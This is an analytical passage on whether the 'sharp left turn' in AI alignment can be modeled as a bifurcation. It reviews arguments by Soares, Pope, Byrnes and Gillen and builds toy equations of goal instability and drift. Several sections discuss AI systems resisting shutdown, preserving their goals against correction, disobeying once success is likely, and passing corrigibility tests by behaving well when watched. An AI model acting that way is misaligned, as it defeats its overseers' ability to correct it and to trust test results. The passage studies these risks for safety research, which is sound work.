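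## Whether the sharp left turn can be modeled as a bifurcation

The tests in the previous section apply to changes that researchers can produce and repeat. The *sharp left turn* is a prediction about future AI systems, so the evidence for and against it is mostly arguments. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate, defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities start to generalize across many domains but its earlier alignment properties do not.

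### The claim

The term "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects some AI eventually to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, mostly without specific training for its most skilled feats. Soares expects its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, to prove shallow at the same moment. In Soares's example, a fictional company trains AI systems in many games and simulations to pursue goals stated in English, to accept shutdown and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works until the systems' capabilities increase sharply. After that, the training against errors in reasoning still works, but the training to accept shutdown fails.

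Soares explains the difference by arguing that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", because an AI can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many different tasks. What the AI optimizes for is a free parameter in this well, and no comparably strong well pulls that parameter toward what the developers want. Sliding into the capabilities well also tends to break existing constraints, because a system with almost any objective has reasons to avoid being shut down. Soares cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favored reproduction and produced appetites for food and sex, but when humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their aim.

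Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later divided the claim into parts that can be true or false separately: that capabilities generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition, and that people cannot intervene in time. They list abruptness as optional, since capabilities could also generalize continuously. The change could be abrupt if many skills improve steadily but are all held back by one missing skill, such as an understanding of the system's own situation. A sharp left turn therefore need not be a bifurcation, even if the essential parts of Soares's prediction are right.

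### The dispute over evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. A brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. Once culture let humans pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than evolution could change genes. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no similar untapped source of rapid progress.

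Pope still considers fast progress possible, through AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data, but expects it to be less abrupt and easier to study. Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects no advance to ruin any of the techniques, though some techniques would need adjusting. Researchers can test this by combining a technique with an advance and measuring the result. Pope regards systems that refine their own training data as the riskier case, because feedback could shift their values away from human ones.

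Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for training, but argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that Pope's account of culture omits an important point, that progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes judged that the public AI models of the time could not yet do all of this on their own to any significant degree. A system that can do so will keep inventing options its designers never considered, which will keep changing the conditions under which its motives have to work. Its capabilities will still work under the new conditions because experiments and logic expose false beliefs in any domain, but nothing comparable exposes bad goals.

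Byrnes also presents Pope and Beren Millidge's opposite argument, that alignment generalizes *further* than capabilities. People usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one, and an AI could learn that preference long before it had the skill. Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to how closely people will supervise AI systems, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

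Pope's argument is strong against using human history to predict a sudden jump. It is weaker against Soares's point about the free parameter, which would hold even if capabilities rose slowly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides some evidence that alignment training can fail to carry over. Training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected its behavior on tests close to that training, but the two kinds of document gave similar results on more realistic chat and agent tests. The study covered one method on one model and did not involve a leap in capability.

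### What a model has to specify

A bifurcation model needs a state, a slowly changing parameter, an intended target that attracts nearby states, and a term that destabilizes the target as the parameter grows. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) shows how precisely the state and the target's attraction can be defined for a small trained agent. With the policy and the goal fixed, every state leads to exactly one next state, so researchers can list all the attractors and count how many states lead to the goal and how many end in some other fixed point or cycle.

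Discussions of advanced AI are usually much less definite. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, describes a landscape in which harmful behaviors are negative attractors, human flourishing is a positive one, and rules are hills that steer the system away from harm. A modeler would have to specify what the landscape's horizontal axes measure and what changes its shape before using it to predict a bifurcation.

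*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) comes closer to modeling the sharp left turn as a bifurcation. The state can be a single number for the degree of misalignment, and a safe equilibrium near zero disappears when a parameter $\alpha$ exceeds a critical value. Perrier acknowledges that what $\alpha$ represents is an open question, and suggests computing power, data, "agenticness" or the strength of adversarial attacks. There is also an error in the worked example. Its landscape, $V = x^3 - \alpha x$, has equilibria only for positive $\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ through zero creates a stable state instead of destroying one. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ fixes this, but the model then has no stable state beyond the threshold, so it cannot predict how bad the outcome would be.

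### Three toy models

Three simple equations illustrate different ways an intended goal could fail. In each, $x$ is the distance between the AI's goal and the intended one, and $c$ is the AI's capability in arbitrary units. None of the equations comes from data.

In the *instability model*,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (c-1)x + x^3 - x^5,$$

training and oversight correct a deviation at a rate of 1, while capability amplifies it in proportion to its size. This is the earlier equation for a hard loss of stability, with $c-1$ in place of $\mu$. The goal therefore jumps from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ when $c$ passes 1, and returns only when $c$ falls below 0.75.

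In the *shrinking-basin model*,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \frac{c\,x^2}{1+x^2},$$

a deviation reinforces itself in proportion to its square while it is small. A slightly wrong goal gets almost no help from capability, but a well-developed one does, perhaps because the AI can plan to protect it. The target is stable at every $c$, with an eigenvalue of $-1$. When $c$ exceeds 2, there are two other equilibria, at

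$$x = \frac{c \pm \sqrt{c^2-4}}{2}.$$

The smaller value is the edge of the target's basin, and the larger is a rival attractor. As $c$ increases from 2.5 to 10, the edge moves in from 0.5 to 0.10 and the rival attractor moves out from 2 to 9.9.

| Model | Capability $c$ | Recovery rate after a tiny push | Smallest push that is not undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| Instability | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
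| Instability | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Shrinking basin | 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shrinking basin | 5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Shrinking basin | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

At $c = 0.99$ in the instability model and $c = 10$ in the shrinking-basin model, a push of about 0.1 is enough to make the system lose the goal. But recovery from tiny pushes is 100 times slower in the instability model, because capability there amplifies small deviations in proportion to their size, while in the shrinking-basin model it amplifies them in proportion to the square of their size. Nobody has measured which kind of amplification occurs in any AI system.

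In the *drift model*, nothing pulls the goal back:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v + \text{noise}.$$

Here $v$ is a steady push, which may be zero. If each new generation of a system adds an independent random error of typical size 0.05, the total error is typically about 0.16 after 10 generations and 0.5 after 100. The intended goal was never an attractor, so it could not be lost in a bifurcation.

The instability and shrinking-basin models both assume that $x = 0$ is an exact equilibrium, which would require a perfect training signal. If we add a constant error of 0.01 to the right-hand side, the goal in the instability model drifts to 0.17 and then disappears in a fold at $c \approx 0.91$ instead of at 1. The same error gives the shrinking-basin model a fold at $c \approx 25$, so its target is no longer stable at every capability.

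A weak restoring force gives yet another result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an aligned fraction $\tau$ that human verification effort $T$ maintains and a drift pressure $D$ erodes:

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = T - \tau(T+D).$$

The aligned fraction settles at $T/(T+D)$. If $T$ is 1 and $D$ rises from 0.25 to 4, alignment falls smoothly from 80% to 20%, with no threshold. The recovery rate is $T + D$, so it rises from 1.25 to 5 as alignment gets worse, which makes fast recovery a misleading sign of safety. If verification stops, alignment decays exponentially toward zero.

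### Which model fits Soares's argument

The drift model fits Soares's central remark best. If the capabilities well has a free parameter, a system can be just as capable with one goal as with another, and the pressure toward capability does not restore a goal that has shifted. The two-weight network without weight decay is similar, because training pulls the weights onto a curve of solutions but not toward any particular point on it.

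Soares's remark about constraints is closer to the instability model. The developers' training makes the AI accept shutdown, and a growing incentive to survive works against that training until the incentive outweighs it. But Soares does not say that recovery from small departures would become slower and slower beforehand, or that the change would show hysteresis. His description of the alignment properties as "shallow" would also fit a small basin. He also expects that people have already seen most of the evidence that could serve as advance warning, whereas under the instability model a new warning would appear near the threshold.

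The toy models also assume that someone raises $c$ slowly from outside, whereas in Soares's account capability slides into a well on its own, which makes it a second state variable, and possibly a fast one. Suppose $c$ in the instability model jumps from 0.5 to 2. Every test before the jump would find a steady recovery rate of 0.5. Afterward, a deviation of 0.001 grows tenfold about every 2.3 units of time. Pope's argument against a sudden release of capability matters most here, because a slower rise would leave time to detect the slowing recovery even if it did not prevent the loss.

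Other writers argue that alignment does have a restoring force. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano as expecting an AI with slightly distorted preferences to build successors in which the distortion persists or grows, as in the drift model. But he expects a *corrigible* AI, meaning one that helps its overseers correct it, to help reduce the error. Even if it understands what they want imperfectly, it knows that they would prefer it to understand better.

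Another stabilizing force that Krakovna and colleagues consider is the incentive an AI has to preserve its goals if it can reason about them. This incentive might grow with capability, but it would apply to whatever goal the AI had, so it would make a bad goal harder to correct as well as keep a good one from drifting.

In experiments, current agents show some resistance to goal drift, but not in all directions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task from earlier goal-drift research, but often abandoned it when the preceding context pushed them to. This resembles a basin of attraction with an edge, though the study did not map one. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted giving up those values.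 Violations also tended to become more frequent as context accumulated.

### Warning, reversal and gradual testing

| | Instability | Shrinking basin | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Recovery from small pushes slows, if capability rises slowly | Only larger pushes reveal the change early | Pushes are never undone, even at low capability |
| Reversal by reducing capability | Works below $c = 0.75$ | Works below $c = 2$ | Has no effect on the goal |
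| Reversal by correcting the goal | Fails while $c$ is above 1 | Works if the correction lands inside the basin | Works, but the goal drifts again |
| Gradual testing | Useful if testers measure recovery | Useful only if the tests are as severe as real use | Useful if testers keep measuring the error |

In the shrinking-basin model without the constant error, the goal recovers halfway from a push of 0.09 in 0.83 units of time at $c = 2.5$ and in 2.3 units at $c = 10$. Above $c \approx 11.2$, it does not recover from a push of that size. Testers who used pushes of 0.001 would see almost no change in recovery time. The barrier that noise must overcome falls about twentyfold between $c = 2.5$ and $c = 10$, although tiny fluctuations still fade at the same rate.

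Jeremy Gillen makes a similar point without equations in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Suppose shipbuilders can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builders fix until every test goes well. To prepare for the storm, they need a theory of how it differs from the lake. For an AI, the storm is what it faces after it has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen expects testing to remove the visible problems quickly and then stop providing information. Training against a bad behavior may remove its cause or only teach the system to pass the test.

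Gillen accepts that better testing improves the odds somewhat, and admits that listing ways for a design to fail could lead someone to overestimate the risk. The argument is weakest against the drift model, where measurable errors accumulate before any storm. It also depends on there being no good theory of how testing differs from use, and one could be developed.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that the degree of alignment people need approaches perfection as AI capability grows, provided that the AI's appetite for additional resources grows without limit relative to theirs. This result limits how much error people can tolerate. It resembles a shrinking basin, but it doesn't determine whether an error of a given size would grow or fade, so the tolerable error could shrink to almost nothing while the AI's goal remained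 stable.

### Objections to modeling goals this way

A single number may not be enough to describe an agent's goal. Describing agents that keep protecting privacy while dropping other instructions takes at least two. Near a local bifurcation, center-manifold reduction would justify using one or two variables, but only if the full system has an equilibrium and recovers quickly from disturbances in the other directions. A free parameter of the kind Soares describes violates the second condition, because many directions may have no restoring force.

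A high-dimensional system could also be less likely to have a stable goal. If a million directions each had an independent 99.999% chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be about 0.005%. But the directions are unlikely to be independent, and training or self-modification may move a system along only a few of them. To judge stability, researchers would therefore have to find out which directions a system moves in, not just count its dimensions.

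Capability involves several parameters that can change separately, such as Perrier's candidates for $\alpha$ or Byrnes's three ingredients of progress. A bifurcation can still occur when many parameters change together, but a threshold one developer finds may not apply to another who adds memory, autonomy and computing power in a different order. As with the cusp in the tilted valley, some paths between the same two endpoints might avoid the jump.

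The hardest objection to answer is that an AI's conduct could change while its goal stays exactly the same. Suppose that an agent gains 1 if it disobeys successfully, loses 4 if someone stops it, and gets 0 if it obeys. With a probability $q$ of success, disobeying pays on average when

$$q - 4(1-q) > 0,$$

which means $q > 0.8$. As the agent becomes more capable, $q$ might rise smoothly from 0.5 to 0.85, and the agent would obey every time until $q$ passed 0.8 and disobey every time after that. If $q$ fell again, so would its willingness to disobey, at the same threshold and without hysteresis. An observer who recorded only outcomes would see a new effective goal, although the agent's preferences had not moved.

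Such an agent would also defeat the test of pushing a system and timing its return. As Gillen points out, an agent that knows about a test of corrigibility can easily pass it. Unlike yeast or water fleas, it could deliberately recover quickly from every push because testers want to see that. Its recovery rate therefore measures its goal only if the agent cannot tell the test from real use, or if researchers can observe the goal in some way other than through its behavior.

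Even an honest agent with a fixed goal could bring about new outcomes as it gained abilities. Byrnes imagines a designer who gave early humans a taste for sugar because it helped them choose good food, and who returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream and Coca-Cola. The humans still like sugar, but they have invented new ways to satisfy that taste. An AI's new abilities could likewise change which outcomes best satisfied its goal. A model of this would need to treat the outcome in the world as the state, the goal as a fixed parameter, and the range of available actions as the parameter that changes. Whether the outcome shifted smoothly or jumped would depend on which actions became available, and in what order.
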